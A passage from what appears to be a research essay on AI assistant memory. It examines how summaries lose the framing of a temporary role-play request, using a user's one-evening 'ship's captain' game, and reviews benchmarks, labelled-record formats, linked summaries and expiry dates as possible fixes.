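Older scores are mainly of historical interest. In the LongMemEval study, GPT-4o answered 91.8% of 97 questions correctly when it read the full history, while ChatGPT with its own memory at the time answered 57.7%. In one often-quoted comparison on Deep Memory Retrieval, a test from the MemGPT paper, repeated summarising scored 35.3% and the full conversation scored 94.4%. But Kfir and Kfir warn that the two figures come from different papers, which used different versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Some of the 59-point gap may therefore be unrelated to memory.

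All these tests score factual recall, so they support the claim about frames only indirectly. A system can answer a question such as "Which room did the captain want Dana to clean first?" from message 4 alone. It could answer every question like that correctly and still miss that the game was over.

### Space, privacy and patterns

Storing the originals takes little space. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a person who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces about 49 megabytes of text a year. Reading back original messages costs more than reading extracted facts because the messages are longer. In An's LoCoMo test, using original chunks cost 65% more per question, though the cost per thousand correct answers was similar, at $12.50 compared with $11.90.

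Condensing conversations also uses tokens. LightMem used about 120,000 tokens to process each conversation history and then saved about 374 tokens per question. The researchers calculated that a user would have to ask about 321 questions before LightMem reduced total token use.

Privacy is a harder problem because the original messages include everything Dana typed, even details a summary would have left out, such as the remark about a bad back. A search could bring any of it into an unrelated conversation. MemFit's rule against deleting anything protects the history but wouldn't suit a user who wants Tuesday's conversation forgotten. On the other hand, if a system stores only originals, as Claude's early chat search did, deleting a conversation leaves no separate summary behind.

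Excerpts also make patterns hard to see. If Dana plays the captain game every evening in November, a search that returns five of the captain's lines can't show whether Dana played on five evenings or thirty, or that Dana always stopped the game. A summary can report all this in one sentence. To learn it from separate messages, the assistant would need the request and the ending from all thirty evenings, and a search based on a question about chores is least likely to return the endings.

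## Summaries written to keep the frame

Excerpts make patterns hard to see, so it would be better to fix summaries than to do without them. Version B suggests that this is possible, since it is short and still keeps the frame. But a system also has to get a model to write summaries like B, and to keep the frame in them through later rewrites.

### Labels and brackets

The position of a qualification in a note affects whether it survives. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims on subjects from medicine to office projects, each with a source and a degree of certainty. Each claim had two versions with the same content. For example, one version of a claim about a patient's penicillin allergy had separate lines labelled SOURCE (the patient's adult son) and CERTAINTY (reported but not confirmed). The other version put the same details in brackets after the claim.

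A model received each note along with seven unrelated ones and had to compress all eight into at most 25 words, or at most 12. The same model was then given only the compressed text and classified the claim as stated as established fact, stated with qualification, or absent. The table combines the results for both word limits.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled notes that kept their standing | 30.3% | 56.1% |
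| Bracketed notes that kept their standing | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Claims that did better with labels | 37 | 30 |
| Claims that did better with brackets | 2 | 8 |

The labels raised retention by about 15 points on both models. Kwon then wrote 60 more claims, published a prediction before running them on Haiku, and got a difference of 15.6 points.

Adding a sentence to a bracketed note, which made it longer than the labelled one, didn't lead either model to keep the note's standing more often. Stating the source and certainty in plain full sentences worked about as well as labelling them, though the data can't show that the two are equal. Version B consists of such sentences, so it may already be fairly durable.

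This supports the view that the fault lies in how models write summaries, since only the form differed while the model, the word limit and the information stayed the same. But on Haiku, about 70% of the labelled notes still lost their standing, so a good form was often not enough at these word limits.

Not all of these losses would matter for Dana. A summary that dropped the captain would do no harm, so only the claims stored as bare facts resemble version C. At the 25-word limit, Haiku dropped 45% of the labelled claims and stored 11% as bare facts, compared with 52% and 28% of the bracketed claims. Among the claims Haiku kept, 20% of the labelled ones and 57% of the bracketed ones had become bare facts.

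The advantage was small at looser limits, where the models had less to cut. An earlier set of ten claims showed a difference of only 3.7 points, which could have been chance. The claims also varied in source and certainty, but not in whether something was a game or how long it would last.

A qualification may be hard to restore once it is gone. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a model restore what it had left out of eight of them. The model put the missing words in brackets, but the next compression removed them again, and the final result never changed. It seems better to require the information from the start. Kwon compares this to languages in which speakers must mark grammatically whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English doesn't require this, so a model that is short of space can leave it out.

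### A record for a temporary role

SOURCE and CERTAINTY would not be the right labels for Dana's evening, because nobody doubts that Dana asked for a captain. A record of a role needs to show whose idea it was, what it was for and when it stopped. Version C could become:

| Field | Entry | Evidence in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| ROLE | Gruff ship's captain, in a game | "play a gruff ship's captain" |
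| REQUESTED BY | Dana | The sender of the first message |
| PURPOSE | Getting through the chores | "order me through my chores" |
| BEGAN | Tuesday evening, for that evening only | The date and "Just for tonight" |
| ENDED | Tuesday evening, by Dana | "Game over, thanks." |
| STILL WANTED | Not stated | None |

A model could fill in the first five fields from the transcript, although PURPOSE takes some interpretation because Dana may have wanted fun as much as clean dishes. It would have to guess at STILL WANTED, because Dana didn't ask for a permanent captain but no message shows whether Dana would enjoy another game next week. The prompt has to allow "Not stated", or the model may make up an answer. Kwon considers a confidently wrong entry worse than a missing one, and a program that only checks whether every field is filled would not detect the wrong entry.

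The record has no field for a "teasing bond", so there is no obvious place to put that invention. Some gaps are also easier for a program to find in the record than in a sentence like "The assistant is Dana's gruff captain." If the system writes to memory during the banter, ENDED stays empty, and a program can look for empty fields a day later.

Changes of mind would be harder to record. In Kwon's experiment, labels often did worst on claims whose sources disagreed, because one SOURCE field had to hold two accounts. If Dana ended the game on Tuesday and wrote "I miss the captain" on Friday, a single STILL WANTED field would have the same problem. Separate dated entries would probably work better.

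Nobody seems to have tested a record like this one. The nearest evidence is another pilot by Kwon, in which a model had to write ten notes, each with four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty and the time when it held. The model filled in all four every time. That is encouraging when the conversation contains the answers, but less so for a field like STILL WANTED, because the conversation often won't contain the answer.

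### Rules in existing prompts

Some memory prompts already contain rules that would suit Dana's evening. The most detailed are in *DyadMem*, whose designers used them to prepare the benchmark's reference answers:

- The model must not store the literal content of jokes, sarcasm or exaggeration as a lasting fact. If a user says "my son is such a pig", the model should normally record an event, such as the user's frustration with the son.
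- A one-off request about format is not a lasting rule for the assistant.
- The present tense alone doesn't show that something is still true.
- When the model records that a state has ended, it must delete the old entry in the same update.

Under these rules, a summary should record Dana's game as an event that happened on Tuesday, and should not record "I'd be lost without you, Captain" as a fact about Dana's feelings. The rules don't mention role-play, though, so a model would have to handle it as it would a joke.

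Nine people reviewed the resulting answers, but *DyadMem* did not compare memories written with and without the rules, so it can't show how much the rules help. In one experiment, the models being tested received a shorter prompt that had no rule about jokes.

The benchmark also suggests that models record events poorly. Across 20 models, the average F1 score, which falls with both missed and wrong entries, was about 50% for memories of the assistant's role and 16% for memories of events. A model that correctly treats Dana's game as an event may therefore not record it, though that would still be better than storing the captain as the assistant's role.

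*Learning User-Aware Recall* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model labels every extracted fact as past, present or future, as objective or subjective, and as certain or speculative. The model also lists the messages each fact came from. None of these labels means "pretend", although "past" would help with a game that is over.

A second prompt tells the model to combine these facts across conversations, giving exact dates and counts and leaving out personality claims and speculation. This would be a good way to summarise Dana's thirty evenings. But a third prompt then tells the model to turn the combined facts into a profile of the user's "stable traits" without listing every event. Although this prompt warns against inferring too much, "Dana asked for a captain on thirty evenings" could still become "Dana likes firm direction" in the profile, which the model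 that answers Dana always receives.

When the researchers tested the system without the labels, its score on LoCoMo fell from 43.2 to 41.2, and on questions about time it fell from 52.5 to 47.6. The system uses the labels to rank memories during a search, so these results show that the labels help it find facts, but not whether they stop a temporary role from becoming permanent. The researchers didn't separately test the rule against personality claims.

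### Summaries that link to the original messages

A summary can also index the conversation, with each line linked to the messages it summarizes. The assistant usually reads only the summary and opens the messages when it needs more detail.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, built a system of this kind called TierMem. It stores conversations unchanged in pages of about 1,000 tokens and links each summary to its pages. For each question, a small model called a router decides whether the summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages, then searches further if necessary. The table shows the results on LoCoMo.

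| What the system reads | Correct answers | Input tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 |
| Summaries, plus pages when the router wants them | 85.1% | 3,980 |
| Original pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 |

The links themselves improved accuracy on the questions that the router passed on, from 77.5% when the system had to search all the pages to 81.7% when it started from the linked ones.

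When Dana asked about the kitchen, a search found "swab the kitchen first" but not the messages that started and ended the game. Links could solve this problem. Ten short messages would fit on one page, so a link from any line about the captain would lead to both "Just for tonight" and "Game over, thanks," unless a page break fell between them.

This works only if the links survive each time a model rewrites the summary. TierMem keeps them when it adds or merges entries. But according to *TrajWiki* (2026), memory systems rarely record which parts of a conversation justified each change.

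The links also have to lead to the right place. A prompt in *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026) requires summaries to point to the entries beneath them, but a model wrote those entries too, and they may already lack the frame. *Memory-R2* (2026) goes back further by tagging each fact with the turn it came from. A single turn can't include both the start and the end of Dana's game, so the tag could be accurate and still miss "Game over", much like the incomplete citations in Smallville.

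Something also has to prompt the model to follow the link. Before training, TierMem's router caught only 44.7% of the questions that the summaries were not enough to answer, and training raised this to 71.7%. Even a perfect router might not help Dana, because it checks whether the summaries contain the answer to a question. If Dana asks about a spreadsheet, the line about the captain is irrelevant to the answer, so nothing would lead the router to check it, even though it could still make the reply gruff.

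An agent can have more specific reasons to check. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads lessons from earlier tasks, each linked to a full record of the attempt behind it. The prompt encourages the agent to open that record if a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson, or if an action fails. Across eight sets of tasks, this agent averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for one that had the same lessons but neither the links nor this prompt. The experiment can't show whether the links or the prompt mattered more.

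On the simulated household, science and crafting tasks, the agent opened a record in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. In such tasks, a failed action usually alerts the agent to a mistake, but an assistant that answers a spreadsheet question gruffly gets no error message. For personas, it might be better to check the original messages before taking on any role or tone from memory, but nobody seems to have tried this.

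Opening the link may still not bring back Dana's own words. In *ACM* (2026), an agent can reopen the messages behind a summary, but a model reads them and returns only bullet points relevant to the agent's query. If the query is about how the captain talks, the model could easily leave out "Game over" as irrelevant.

### When a good record is not enough

Even an accurate record has no effect if the model ignores it in the next session. In Kwon's earlier tests with Alice's access rights, four of the five models treated claims marked "reportedly" as plain statements. A model might read ENDED more carefully, because it marks a fact rather than doubt, but this is only a guess.

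The heading above a memory may also matter. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026), a system met 10 of 19 constraints from earlier sessions when it presented its memories in the usual way, 18 of 19 when it presented them as standing instructions that "remain in force", and 8 of 20 when it presented them as a summary headed "Key points from memory". These numbers are small, but they suggest that "Past events" would be a safer heading for a record of Dana's game than "Standing instructions".

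Some roles have no end to record. If Dana says "Be blunter with me" during work on a cover letter, the ENDED field has to stay empty. The assistant can use the PURPOSE field to limit the bluntness to similar work, or ask Dana. It shouldn't treat the empty field as permission to be blunt about everything, or as proof that the request has lapsed.

Other users want a role to last. Someone who talks to the same companion every night would be annoyed if the assistant kept dropping the character or asking whether to continue. For this user, STILL WANTED should contain the words that made the role permanent, such as "from now on". Treating every role as temporary would be the opposite of version C's mistake.

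### Expiry dates, user review and separate projects

An expiry date would work well for "Just for tonight". A program could end the role on Wednesday morning and keep the record that the game took place, without relying on a model to detect that the game was over. But this requires a stated end, and the date would be wrong if Dana decided to play for another evening. Letting a model choose what to remove is also risky, since about four in five of the models' deletions in *DyadMem*'s tests were mistakes.

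Dana is the best judge of whether the captain is still welcome, so it makes sense to let users see and correct their summaries, as ChatGPT and Claude do. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant for people who need help remembering things, also stores the original words with each summary and shows them when a user wants to know what a memory is based on. When it answers other questions, though, it uses only the summary, so a mistake can affect its replies until someone notices. Dana would have little reason to check the summary until the captain reappeared.

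Project-only memory suits a plan like Willison's pangolin lessons, and it could also keep the captain out of the answers to Dana's tax questions. But Dana would have had to set up a project before starting a game meant to last one evening, and the captain could still become permanent inside that project.
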